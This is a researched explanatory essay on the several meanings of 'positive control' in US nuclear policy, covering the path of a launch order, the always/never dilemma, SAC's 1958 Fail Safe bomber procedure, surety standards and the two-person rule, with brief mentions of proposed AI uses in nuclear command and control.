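# What "positive control" means in nuclear weapons policy and in writing about AI

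## What does control over nuclear weapons have to achieve?

"Positive control" is a term from US nuclear weapons policy that is now also used in writing about artificial intelligence in nuclear forces. Some writers use it to mean confidence that nuclear weapons will fire when the President orders it. Others use it to mean confidence that nobody can fire the weapons, or even gain access to them, without proper authority. Both meanings appear in descriptions of the US system. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists "assuring positive control and preventing unauthorized use" among that system's tasks, which suggests that the two are separate. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, describes positive control as something a weapon's custodian maintains by securing the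 weapon, which largely means preventing unauthorized access.

One phrase came to cover both partly because of how an order to use nuclear weapons travels and what can go wrong on the way.

### The path of an order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, procedures and equipment that give warning of an attack, support the decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. In the United States, those forces are missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives one estimate that NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The US system serves the President, the one person with the legal power to order the use of nuclear weapons. The President does not need the agreement of Congress or the military, as the Congressional Research Service explains elsewhere. Authorized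 use means use ordered by whoever has that legal power.

Knight-Boyle (2025) reconstructs the path step by step in *All the King's Weapons*, using official documents and interviews with former officials. Planners built the system for the case in which enemy missiles are already in the air.

Control first has to provide warning of an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to command centers in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Radars can identify long-range missiles in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch. Analysts want both sources because they use different physics, so a fault that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar too.

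If the threat looks real, officers bring the President into an emergency conference with senior advisers. The head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, would probably brief the President on the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries a satchel with a book of prepared strike plans, and the President can pick one, ask for something else, or wait. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. By some estimates the Congressional Research Service cites, this would leave the President less than ten minutes to decide.

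The President must then prove their identity with a code on a plastic card known as the "biscuit". This code does not unlock anything, contrary to popular belief. The command center in the Pentagon turns the order into an encrypted emergency action message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes to authenticate the message and codes to unlock the weapons. This step could take a minute. If the Pentagon's center has been destroyed, airborne command posts can take over.

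Launch crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. Each squadron of 50 silo missiles has five crews of two officers. The officers in a crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote. Two votes launch the missiles, so they would launch even if six of the ten officers refused. Missiles can't be recalled after launch, and Knight-Boyle puts the delay between order and launch at as little as two minutes for silos and about 15 for submarines.

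A President who starts the process unprompted goes through the same steps without the time pressure. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would then probably take the time to ask questions.

Proposals to use AI cover most of this chain. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop with 30 specialists, older rule-based AI already merges data for early warning. The participants discussed further uses in checking signals and identities, drawing up war plans and advising decision-makers. They thought planning and decision support were riskier than uses such as maintenance.

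### Three different failures

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, another chapter of the *Handbook*, gives the official purpose of NC3 as both ensuring authorized use of nuclear weapons and securing them against accident, theft and unauthorized access or use. Achieving this means preventing three kinds of failure that have little in common.

An authorized order may go unexecuted. The command center is rubble, the radio link is down, the crew refuses, the missile does not start. Planners put part of this in numbers. They calculate the chance that a weapon arrives at its target as

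probability of arrival = system reliability × survival before launch × penetration of defenses.

The formula gives about 0.65 for invented values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. It leaves out the probability that an order never reaches the crew, which NC3 is meant to keep small.

Control must also prevent anyone from deliberately using a weapon without authority, whether a thief, a deranged officer or an allied army in a desperate battle. The defenses are codes, authentication, guards and the two-person rule, which allows access to a weapon only when at least two qualified people are present, each able to detect a wrong act.

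A weapon may also go off by accident, for example if a bomber crashes or lightning strikes. To guard against this, engineers put the parts of the warhead that matter for detonation behind a barrier. Its electrical gates, called stronglinks, open only to a unique pattern of pulses that lightning or static is extremely unlikely to imitate. Weaklinks sit next to them. A nuclear detonation needs these parts, and they break early in a fire or crash, disabling the weapon before the barrier gives way. The Department of Defense requires that the probability of a premature nuclear detonation stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, before the weapon has received the signals that enable and arm it. In a credible accident, the limit is one in a million for a weapon that has not received the enabling signals.

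A defense against one failure may be useless against another. A weaklink can disable a weapon in a fire, where a code would not help, but it cannot stop an officer who has the code.

A strike that the President orders because of a false alarm fits none of the three, since the order is authorized and a system that carries it out has worked as its designers intended. The United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. Knight-Boyle judges the safeguards against accidental and unauthorized launch to be strong, but finds that protection against a mistaken order depends on people following procedure and being willing to object.

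### Always and never

In the *Handbook*, the Department of Defense says a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President has authorized its use, and must "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". According to a footnote, insiders call this the always/never rule.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University who has studied nuclear command for some three decades, calls the always/never rule a dilemma. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feaver (2017) argued that measures that serve one half of the rule can damage the other. The always half matters because an enemy who thinks a clever first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable has a reason to strike early in a crisis. The never half matters because even one detonation could set off an escalation that nobody can stop. Feaver's example is pre-delegation,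 in which leaders authorize lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. An enemy can then no longer win by killing the leaders, but more people could fire the weapons without good reason or in the confusion of a battle.

A permissive action link, or PAL, shows the same trade-off in a single device. It is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). His adviser Jerome Wiesner had sent him a memorandum on the locks' possible purposes, which is in the released file of *NSAM 160*. The easiest aim was to stop a single psychotic individual. It was harder to meet the legal and political requirement of US control, and harder still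 to stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority at a moment of high tension.

A PAL keeps a weapon locked until someone enters the right code, whoever that person is. It stops a thief who lacks the code, but it also stops a loyal, competent crew with a genuine order from the President if an attack has cut the link that would have brought them the code. Commanders could hand out the codes beforehand so that the crew could act, but then a thief who found the code along with the weapon could use the weapon too. American missile crews, in silos and on submarines, depend on codes from outside in much the same way.

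Sometimes the trade-off comes down to choosing a number. Take the five crews of the missile squadron again and suppose, with invented figures, that each crew independently has a 10 percent chance of being unable to act on a genuine order and a one-in-1,000 chance of trying to launch without one. If a launch needs two votes, a genuine order fails about once in 2,200 cases, and an unauthorized launch finds its votes about once in 100,000. If it needs three, the unauthorized launch drops to about one in 100 million, but the genuine order now fails about once in 120. (The real odds are different. The crews also need unlock codes, and whatever disables one crew may well disable its neighbors.)

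Some improvements avoid this trade-off. A sturdier receiver in a silo, for example, makes a genuine order more likely to arrive without making a false one more believable. Feaver thinks earlier generations found improvements that did not worsen the dilemma, but he also warned against tightening control as if doing so had no drawbacks. Subordinates tend to invent workarounds when safeguards keep them from doing their jobs. Their superiors may not know about these workarounds, so control can be looser in practice even when the written rules are strict.

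Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, restate the "always" and "never" halves as a computer security policy under which authorized people can always detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and launch that response, and unauthorized people can never launch. This adds warning to the "always" half, which covers only detonation in the *Handbook* sentence. It also leaves out accidents, which the *Handbook* sentence includes.

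### When contact is lost

The dilemma is most severe when a force loses contact with its commanders. Engineers call a machine fail-safe if a fault leaves it harmless, as when a train loses air pressure and its brakes come on. A nuclear force is fail-safe if it holds back when it loses contact, and fail-deadly if it remains able to fire. A crew that needs a code from outside is part of a fail-safe arrangement, because it cannot launch without contact. If leaders have already given local officers both the codes and the authority to launch, the arrangement is fail-deadly. It need not be automatic, since those officers can still decide whether to fire.

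If a force cannot launch once it loses contact with its commanders, an enemy can disarm it by cutting its communications. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", and thinks that a design prone to failing impotent could undermine deterrence. Some states cannot accept a force that fails impotent, as Narang (2020) points out, so they may change their command arrangements as a crisis develops. The same arsenal could then be fail-safe in normal times and close to fail-deadly in a crisis.

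The American system, so far as public documents describe it, keeps the codes away from the crews and tries to ensure that orders can still reach them in an attack. Aircraft can relay the President's orders if command centers on the ground are destroyed, and one type, the E-6B, can itself launch the missiles in their silos. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that sustaining and modernizing NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. A chapter on pre-delegation in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* adds to always and never the requirement that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than other arms, and notes that some measures to secure this make the dilemma worse. When fewer people may give the order, a launch depends more on being able to reach them.

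### Four meanings of one phrase

"Positive control" can refer to different parts of this problem. What can be called its assured-use meaning is confidence that the forces will carry out an authorized order. Scholars usually pair this with "negative control", the measures that stop unauthorized or accidental use. The prevention meaning is the strict prevention of unauthorized or accidental acts, which is nearly what those scholars call negative control. The custody meaning, common in rules on surety (the official word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together), is continuous physical charge of a weapon and of access to it. The launch-and-return meaning is a 1958 bomber procedure in which crews took off on warning and turned back unless they received a "go" order.

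## What was Strategic Air Command's "positive control" launch?

The bomber procedure was originally called "Fail Safe". The Air Force developed it for Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the long-range nuclear bombers and later also ran the silo missiles. It addressed the risk that a surprise attack would destroy the bombers on the ground while leaders were still working out whether the warning was real. Codes and guards could not protect against this.

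### Why the bombers had to leave early

From October 1957, Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept some of its bombers loaded with bombs and their crews ready to take off within 15 minutes. According to SAC's history of these alerts, *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), 11 percent of the command's bombers and tankers were on alert in 1957 and a third were in 1960.

Even 15 minutes would be too long if the order came late. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and planners expected such missiles to cut the warning of an attack from hours to minutes. According to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), SAC concluded that its bombers might have to take off before anyone had ordered a strike, because messages took time to travel and leaders took time to decide.

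If the alarm was false, someone would then have to stop the bombers. General Thomas Power, who took over SAC in 1957, did not trust the radios to do this. In October he wrote to Air Force headquarters that redirecting the force by high-frequency radio after launch would be "next to impossible". He was asking for a costly new radio system, and Wainstein and colleagues think he was probably overstating his case. Still, a plan that depended on reaching every bomber with an order to come home looked risky. Under "Fail Safe", the crews would instead come home unless they received an order to attack.

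The Air Force's chief of staff explained the procedure to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, on 10 March 1958. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* blames the bombers' vulnerability on poor early warning, slow decision-making and a lack of authority to launch them. It also reports that the chief of staff had already acted. On 1 March he had instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert force automatically under "Fail Safe" in a defense emergency. (An online copy, the U.S. Air Force's *Launching of the Strategic Air Command Alert Force* (1956), has the wrong year. The memorandum's serial number ends in 58, and the order it reports dates from March 1958.)

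### From warning to turn-back

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, published while the Soviet Union was protesting the flights, gives the fullest public account of the steps. It relies on what the Air Force was willing to tell a magazine, but it agrees with the declassified documents on the main points.

The procedure started when radar showed something nobody could identify. SAC's commander or a deputy would choose one of scores of prepared war plans and send some or all of about 70 bases the order to take off. The crews headed toward their targets without knowing whether this was a test. Each bomber flew to a set point on its route, outside enemy territory, and the point was different for every mission.

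By then SAC would probably have found out that the alarm was false and called the bombers back. If a crew reached the point without hearing anything, it had to turn around and go home. If it received the "go" message, it had to check the order with its base, cross-check the message and the radio frequency in case an enemy had sent a decoy, and get a second order confirming the first. Normally only the President could give the final order to attack, which Power would then pass on. Time reported that a group of top officials in Washington could give it if the President was unable to act.

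The procedure therefore let SAC decide that the bombers should take off but left the decision to attack with the President. The chief of staff could thus tell SAC to launch its bombers automatically without giving it the power to start a war.

A crew that turned back at the point was following an instruction given before take-off, and would have done the same if its radio had died. A recall order was a separate message that somebody had to send and the crew had to receive. Wainstein and colleagues list "go" instructions and recalls separately among the messages SAC wanted its radios to carry.

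According to Time, commanders could reverse the attack order even after the bombers had passed the point, right up to the release of the bombs. But a recall that late depended on the same radios that Power had complained about. A crew that heard nothing on the way to the point went home, but a crew that had accepted a "go" order and then lost contact would presumably have flown on to its target, so the system was no longer fail-safe after the order and was close to fail-deadly.

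At a National Security Council meeting on 3 April 1958, President Eisenhower asked whether the bombers could stay in the air at the point for a while, so that an order could still reach them. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, answered at the council's 367th meeting on 29 May, according to its record. He reported that the Joint Chiefs liked the idea but that most of the bombers lacked the fuel, because war planners had stretched each aircraft's range to the limit to cover all the targets. Unless the winds were extremely favorable, only a small percentage of the force could circle and still carry out its mission.

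*Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, describes the bombers as orbiting at the points until they received orders. The 1958 record contradicts this for most of the force. Those crews had to receive orders by the time they reached the point, so the President gained only the time it took them to fly there.

### What the tests showed

The chief of staff told the Joint Chiefs that in tests over the previous few months, the "go" word had reached 95 percent of the aircraft involved. He expected better equipment and procedures to raise that figure to nearly 100 percent.

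Suppose that 100 bombers are in the air and the President orders an attack. If each has a 95 percent chance of receiving the order, about 95 will go on. The other five or so will turn back, because a crew that misses the order must act as if none had been sent.

That number may have been too optimistic. From 15 November 1957 to 15 January 1958, SAC ran a test called NOAHS ARK, in which bombers flew along 12 general routes and tried to pick up the "go" code from ground stations. According to Wainstein and colleagues, 50 of 65 missions succeeded, or 77 percent. At that rate, 23 of the 100 bombers would turn back. The two figures may not be comparable, since a mission could include several aircraft and the memorandum may cover other tests as well. The main causes of failure were poor briefing of crews and problems at supporting ground facilities, both of which SAC could hope to fix.

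Comparing the procedure with its alternatives makes its value clearer. The comparison assumes that a surprise attack would destroy 40 of 100 bombers if they waited on the ground, which is an invented figure. It also assumes that a recall message would get through 95 percent of the time, the memorandum's rate for a "go" message. It leaves out breakdowns, air defenses and crews who disobey.

| Procedure | Bombers that go on to attack after a real attack and a presidential order | Bombers that go on to attack after a false alarm |
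|---|---|---|
| Wait on the ground for the order | 60 | 0 |
| Take off to attack, turn back if recalled | 100 | 5 |
| Take off, turn back unless told to go | 95 | 0 |

The radio link is equally good in the second and third rows, but its failures have different consequences. If the bombers need a recall to stop them, five of them attack the Soviet Union after a false alarm. If they need a "go" order, the United States retaliates with 95 bombers instead of 100. Compared with waiting on the ground, "Fail Safe" did better on the "always" half of the always/never dilemma and, on these assumptions, no worse on the "never" half.

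However, both zeros in the last column are based on assumptions. The chief of staff had a measured rate for how often the "go" word arrived, but gave none for how often a crew might continue without it. He wrote only that the launch would carry no risk if the alert was false.

The 95 percent figure also came from peacetime. A new single side band radio system, which carried voice much farther, was working by March 1960, and Wainstein and colleagues say that SAC could then count on "positive control" with high reliability. They add that nuclear explosions might have blacked out the system and that its transmitters were unprotected and at fixed sites. One strike on a ground station could have cut off many bombers. In a real war, then, the share turning back might have been close to zero or far above 5 percent.

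### How "Fail Safe" became "Positive Control"

At the Council meeting of 29 May 1958, Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, briefed the members on the procedure "formerly known as 'Fail Safe' and now christened 'Positive Control'". The record does not give a reason for the change or name the person who proposed it. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, which introduces the published documents, also mentions the renaming without explaining it.

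Escaping bad publicity is a plausible motive for the change of name. In April the Soviet Union had asked the United Nations Security Council to act urgently against flights by nuclear-armed American aircraft toward its frontiers. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* records the President's "real distress" that the Defense Department had apparently approved the press releases that led to the complaint. Christian Herter, a senior State Department official, found that the whole "Fail Safe" concept had been public since November 1957. The new name appeared a few weeks after the complaint. But none of these documents gives that motive, and Cutler may just as well have been passing on a change the Air Force had made for its own reasons.

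Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler published the novel *Fail-Safe* in 1962, four years after the Council meeting, so the novel played no part.

The chief of staff had already used the phrase "positive assurance" twice in the March memorandum. The first time, it meant assurance that the bombers would not continue to their targets without specific instructions, which is close to the prevention meaning of "positive control". The second time, it meant assurance that part of the retaliatory force would be safely in the air, which belongs with the assured-use meaning. The same adjective was therefore used for both aims, though this doesn't show where the new name came from.

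The new term caught on quickly, and its meaning soon became looser. On 9 July 1958 Eisenhower heard a *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958), in which the Air Force asked to fly fully assembled nuclear weapons in peacetime. The briefer first used "positive control" for the procedure in which aircraft returned home at or before a set point. Later he said that bombers on patrol would "always be under positive control by SAC Headquarters through code and special radio". Here the term meant being constantly within reach of headquarters. A bomber with a dead radio would still have been following the procedure, but it would no longer have been under positive control in this second sense.

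### Bombers that were already in the air

Those patrols were part of a plan for airborne alert, which meant keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. Bombers already flying could not be destroyed on their runways and were closer to their targets. Under the July plan, one B-52 would leave Loring Air Force Base in Maine every six hours for a 20-hour flight. Each would have enough fuel to reach targets in the Soviet Union for about 18 of those hours, so three bombers, each carrying two weapons, would always be in range.

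SAC tested airborne alert from September to December 1958 in an exercise called Head Start. Burr (2010), who published the Air Force's film about it, describes how headquarters kept in touch with crews through frequent "Foxtrot" radio messages. Most needed no answer, but a "no test" message would have committed the crew to combat. As with launches from the ground, crews needed an order before they could attack, but bombers on airborne alert stayed on their circuits while they waited. This may be where the picture of bombers orbiting at the fail-safe points came from.

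Positive control did not prevent accidents, and airborne alert made them more likely because it put complete weapons into aircraft that might crash. Earlier bombs had needed a crew member to insert the nuclear components, but the new "sealed-pit" weapons were ready for war when the aircraft took off. The Air Force told Eisenhower that the chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation approached zero. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, from August 1958, records that John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that the conventional explosive in a bomb could go off and scatter plutonium. He recommended that the flights take off only from Loring. Eisenhower did not let the Head Start bombers carry nuclear weapons until mid-October.

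SAC had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert training sorties by 1961, and it mounted an actual airborne alert during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The program ended after B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear detonation, but both spread radioactive debris.

### What the procedure could not stop

The chief of staff had acknowledged that missiles could not be turned back, so he would not want to launch them on a warning that might be false. He expected future warning radars to be prone to false warnings, which was part of his case for launching bombers first. SAC put its first Atlas missile on alert in October 1959. In July 1960 the National Security Council's planning staff, whose paper is in Burr's 2001 collection, doubted that US doctrine would allow anyone to launch unrecallable missiles solely because a warning system had reported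 an attack. The staff considered the ability to recall bombers an important advantage. As missiles made up a larger share of the force, the launch-and-return meaning of "positive control" applied to less of it.

Another limit was inside the aircraft. The July 1958 briefing describes to the President the steps for dropping an armed bomb, using a B-47 as the example. A crew member had to pull a locking pin out of the bomb rack by hand. Someone then had to work a sealed release handle or set the release switches, and the weapon could not arm until it had left the aircraft. These steps made it very hard to drop a live bomb by mistake, but they would not have stopped a crew that had decided to attack, because the crew had to be able to complete them to carry out a genuine order.

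Don Clawson, an Air Force pilot whose memoir Burr quotes in 2010, wrote that, contrary to what films suggested, the B-52 had no electronic interlock to stop a crew from arming and dropping its weapons. Looking back, he was amazed at the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity. The bombers turned around at the fail-safe point because their crews followed instructions, and nothing on board would have forced them to. A permissive action link would have stopped a crew without the code from arming the weapons.

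The turn-back rule also could not protect against a false "go" order, because it applied only when crews heard nothing. If they heard a convincing order that the President had not given, only the authentication checks could stop them from carrying it out.

### An answer to *Dr. Strangelove*

Novelists and film-makers wrote about false orders. In *Fail-Safe*, attack orders go out to SAC's bombers by accident. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged general sends his wing of bombers against the Soviet Union. The Air Force seems to have made a documentary in reply, "SAC Command Post", in 1963 and 1964. Burr put it online in 2010 and found no evidence that anyone had shown it publicly before.

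The documentary shows SAC's underground headquarters near Omaha, where controllers sit by a gold telephone that would carry the President's order. It describes "positive control" as the guarantee that bombers return to base if their pilots do not receive a "go" message. It also explains that crew members had to act together, first to authenticate the order and then to drop bombs or launch missiles.

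This description of the procedure was accurate but only partly answered the fears. The return rule would not have prevented the attack in *Fail-Safe*, because the bombers in that story do receive an order. The rule that crew members must act together is a serious safeguard against one disturbed individual, but it offers much less protection against a crew that agrees to attack or is deceived by a false order. Burr notes that the film glosses over how far crews could act on their own and the dangers of airborne alert. The film also leaves out pre-delegation, which had begun in secret under Eisenhower.

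The Air Force's reason for shelving the film is unclear. Burr suggests that the film's emphasis on readiness for nuclear war no longer suited President Johnson's administration, which wanted calmer relations with Moscow.

SAC used the term for launches of its alert force in July 1960, when the general in charge of its new airborne command post had authority to launch the bombers "under positive control". The term was still in use in 1963 or 1964, when it appeared in the documentary. It is uncertain how long SAC kept using it after that, but the need for a standing launch-and-return procedure ended by 28 September 1991, when SAC took its bombers off daily alert.

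## What does "positive control" mean in US surety and two-person rules?

After Strategic Air Command's bombers came off alert in 1991, the phrase "positive control" stayed in the rules for the day-to-day care of nuclear weapons. In those rules, it has more to do with guards, locks, codes and signatures than with bombers in flight.

### A formula with a changeable ending

According to the official formula, US nuclear weapons must be "safe, secure, and under positive control". The Department of Defense calls this "surety" in its *Handbook*, but admits in a footnote that the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of the term.

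Officials agree on safety and security but differ on the third term. The Department of Defense usually uses "control". The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), which governs the agency that designs and builds the weapons, uses "use control", and Department of Defense doctrine for the Air Force uses "reliability". The third term even changes within one Department of Defense press release, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, which opens with the "positive control" formula but later quotes a senior official, Deborah Rosenblum, on weapons that are "safe, secure, and reliable".

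"Reliable" and "under control" mean different things. A reliable weapon works when the President orders its use, but a weapon in a locked vault can be under control, in the ordinary sense, even if it doesn't work at all.

The *Handbook* explains the whole formula by the always/never rule, without matching either half of the rule to a particular word. Its discussion of safety is mostly about accidents, and its discussion of security is mostly about theft and intruders, so both terms belong to "never". If the formula is also meant to cover "always", "positive control" must include at least some of the assured-use meaning, because it is the only term left. The department's detailed rules are evidence against that reading.

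### Four standards, all about prevention

The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), also known as DoD Instruction 3150.02. They contain four standards, and each starts with the word "prevent". In plain words:

1. A weapon in an accident, or one that a crew drops in an emergency, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
2. Nobody may deliberately pre-arm, arm, launch or release a weapon without emergency war orders or direction from a competent authority.
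3. None of those steps may happen inadvertently, either in normal conditions or in a credible accident.
4. Nobody may gain unauthorized access to a weapon or take unauthorized action, physically or digitally, that could lead to its loss or to any of those steps.

(To pre-arm a weapon is to set it up so that arming, launching or releasing it starts the sequence that ends in a detonation.)

No standard requires a weapon to work when the President orders its use. In the rules, readiness is mainly a limit on surety. The military must build surety into how it stores, moves and deploys weapons, "consistent with operational requirements". That qualification would be largely unnecessary if surety already included readiness to fire.

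The Department of Defense also defines "prevent" weakly, as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance. Its *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) sets numerical limits, which loosen as an attack proceeds. For a missile warhead, the limit on premature detonation in normal conditions is one in a billion before launch and one in 10,000 between launch and the final arming signal. For a bomb that has received its pre-arm signal, the limit is one in 1,000 for a premature detonation that would endanger the aircraft. A weapon designed to meet the stricter limit all the way to the target might fail to detonate there.

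Surety also covers some of the "always" half. The 2024 definition includes preventing any "degradation of weapon effectiveness", so a saboteur who quietly disabled a warhead would have caused a surety failure. The Department of Energy calls that harm "denial of authorized use" and requires design features that allow timely authorized use while blocking or delaying unauthorized use. Its separate order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons*, calls for measures "to ensure authorized use when directed by proper authority". Air Force doctrine calls the always/never dilemma the "usability paradox".

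### A standard that may still be waiting

Only the standard on access changed in 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), which the instruction replaced, required the military to "ensure adequate security of nuclear weapons". The new wording specifies what security must prevent and adds digital means. Rosenblum said that the standards had "not substantively changed since they were developed in 1960". The department said it made the update because it increasingly relies on digital technology as it replaces Cold War systems.

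The department also changed the sentence that introduces the standards. In the 2013 version, the standards' purpose was to let the department carry out its nuclear mission in "a safe, secure, and reliable manner". The 2024 version adds "through the prevention of deliberate unauthorized use". The addition moves the text further toward prevention, but it fits oddly with standards that also cover accidents.

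The instruction took effect on 17 December 2024, but its one new standard had apparently not come into force by 10 July 2026. Under the instruction, changes to the standards have to wait until the department publishes implementing rules and the armed services revise their own. The implementing manual, issued in 2014 and last amended in May 2021, still has the old security standard. The department, now called the Department of War, lists no newer version in its *DoW Issuances*, which has entries up to 10 July 2026.

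The Department of Energy revised its counterpart rules in August 2026. The department requires two independent measures against each credible chain of events that could lead to an unintended detonation during work on a nuclear explosive, so that one can still break the chain if the other fails. The rules cover the department's own operations and contractors, and do not bring the military's new standard into effect.

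### What "control" covers

The 2024 instruction has definitions of "control", "use control" and "positive measures", but none of "positive control".

The Department of Defense defines control as measures to control and direct nuclear forces "to ensure against unauthorized use", and to keep or restore physical control of the weapons. That covers the prevention and custody meanings, but not carrying out orders. Yet the definition lists use control as one part of control, and use control consists of measures that "allow the authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use". The broader term therefore has a narrower purpose than one of its parts, and the glossary does not reconcile the two definitions.

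The Department of Defense's 2013 directive was clearer. It divided control of nuclear weapons into use control and nuclear command and control, which is the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, so getting an order to the forces was part of control. The 2024 instruction that replaced it still defines nuclear command and control but no longer includes it in the definition of control. Someone who reads "positive control" as an emphatic form of "control" would therefore take it to mean something close to assured use under the 2013 directive, but mostly prevention and custody under the 2024 instruction.

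"Positive measures" are procedures, safeguards and design features intended expressly to ensure safety, security and control. Air Force doctrine gives permissive action links, personnel screening and the two-person rule as examples. "Positive" here seems to mean that somebody has taken a definite step instead of trusting that nothing will go wrong. The Department of Defense says in its manual that no such measure gives absolute assurance, so the military layers them. In these rules, "positive control" most naturally reads as control that rests on such measures, though the department never says so.

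The instruction uses "positive control" only once, in its definition of unauthorized access. Every weapon has an exclusion area around it, usually bounded by the walls, floor and ceiling of a building. Being there counts as unauthorized access "in the absence of positive control and preventive measures".

Suppose an electrician has to repair a light inside the area. There is no unauthorized access if two qualified people escort the electrician and watch the work, but there is if the electrician walks in alone, even without going near the weapon. Positive control in this sentence seems to mean whatever makes a person's presence harmless, such as an escort or a guard.

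The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) supports that reading. Its sentence about entering an exclusion area is almost identical to the one in the 2024 instruction, but it has "positive preventive measures" instead of "positive control and preventive measures". Whoever wrote the later sentence may have thought the two phrases meant nearly the same thing, or may just have been careless.

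The definition has a gap that matters more now that the weapons depend on software. The new standard covers unauthorized access "by physical or digital means", but the glossary defines unauthorized access as close physical proximity to a weapon. An intruder who reached a weapon system through a network would not have "access" in that sense, though the ban on unauthorized actions presumably covers this case. The 2014 manual's definition of access was broader because it included electrical proximity.

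### Positive control as custody

Officially, custody is responsibility for controlling, moving, and transferring a weapon, and for access to it. The Department of Defense uses this meaning when its *Handbook* refers to custodians maintaining positive control.

The 2014 manual requires a courier receipt system "to ensure positive control" when one unit hands a weapon to another during transport. Each weapon always has a named holder, who remains responsible for it until someone else signs for it. The receipts make it hard for a weapon to go missing unnoticed, but they would not stop an armed thief or help to carry a President's order.

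The manual's other use of the phrase is harder to classify. In a passage on use control, the Department of Defense says that the requirement to "maintain positive control of nuclear weapons" does not change in war. It then describes American bombs that allied aircraft would deliver for NATO. An American unit keeps custody of these bombs in peacetime. It may transfer them to the allied unit only after NATO commanders give the mission to the delivery units and a valid nuclear control order arrives through American channels. The American unit keeps custody until an order authorizes the bombs' release. That order normally arrives with the order to transfer them.

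Custody here prevents an ally from using a weapon without American consent. It is meant to end when the right order arrives, and a custodian who then refused to hand over the bomb would be blocking authorized use. The manual uses the single phrase "positive control" for the whole rule, which combines custody with prevention and leaves room for assured use.

### The two-person rule

Nobody may work on a nuclear weapon alone. The Air Force calls this rule the two-person concept and details it in *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). An area where the rule applies is called a "no-lone zone".

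Under the two-person rule, a commander must authorize each person, and a supervisor must verify that they qualify. Both people need certification under the personnel reliability program, which screens their medical and personnel records and monitors their behavior afterwards. They must have completed surety training, be assigned to the task, and know its surety requirements. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". A guard who has never seen a warhead serviced would not meet this last condition just by standing next to a technician.

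Some pairs do not count even if both people seem qualified:

- Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team.
- A person who controls entry to the zone cannot pair up with somebody inside it.
- Anyone whom the Department of Energy has cleared to see certain information on how to defeat a weapon's safeguards cannot be on a team with access to a weapon.

Team members must know enough to catch a wrong act, but the last exclusion keeps out people who know how to commit the worst one.

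A breach occurs when one person alone in a no-lone zone "has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage" a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, even if nobody did anything wrong. Anyone who detects a breach must report it. A momentary lapse is not a violation if nobody had that opportunity. Partners may briefly lose sight of each other when the task makes constant observation unsafe or impossible. On a larger team, one member may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is.

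The Air Force permits deviations from the two-person rule in three situations. The first is when the safety rules for a particular weapon system allow one. The second is an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon, though war exercises do not count as emergencies. The third is maintenance at a missile launch control center after crews have removed all its critical components. One qualified person may then watch the door alone, but the entrance must have two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations, so no one can open it alone.

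In an emergency, the Department of Defense allows a crew to jettison a weapon under approved procedures to save an aircraft. Even then, American units must keep custody of weapons until a valid order permits a transfer to an ally, and nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

The Air Force also now claims less about what the rule achieves. In its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the rule was meant to "make sure that a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act". In the 2020 instruction that replaced that text, the rule is meant to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

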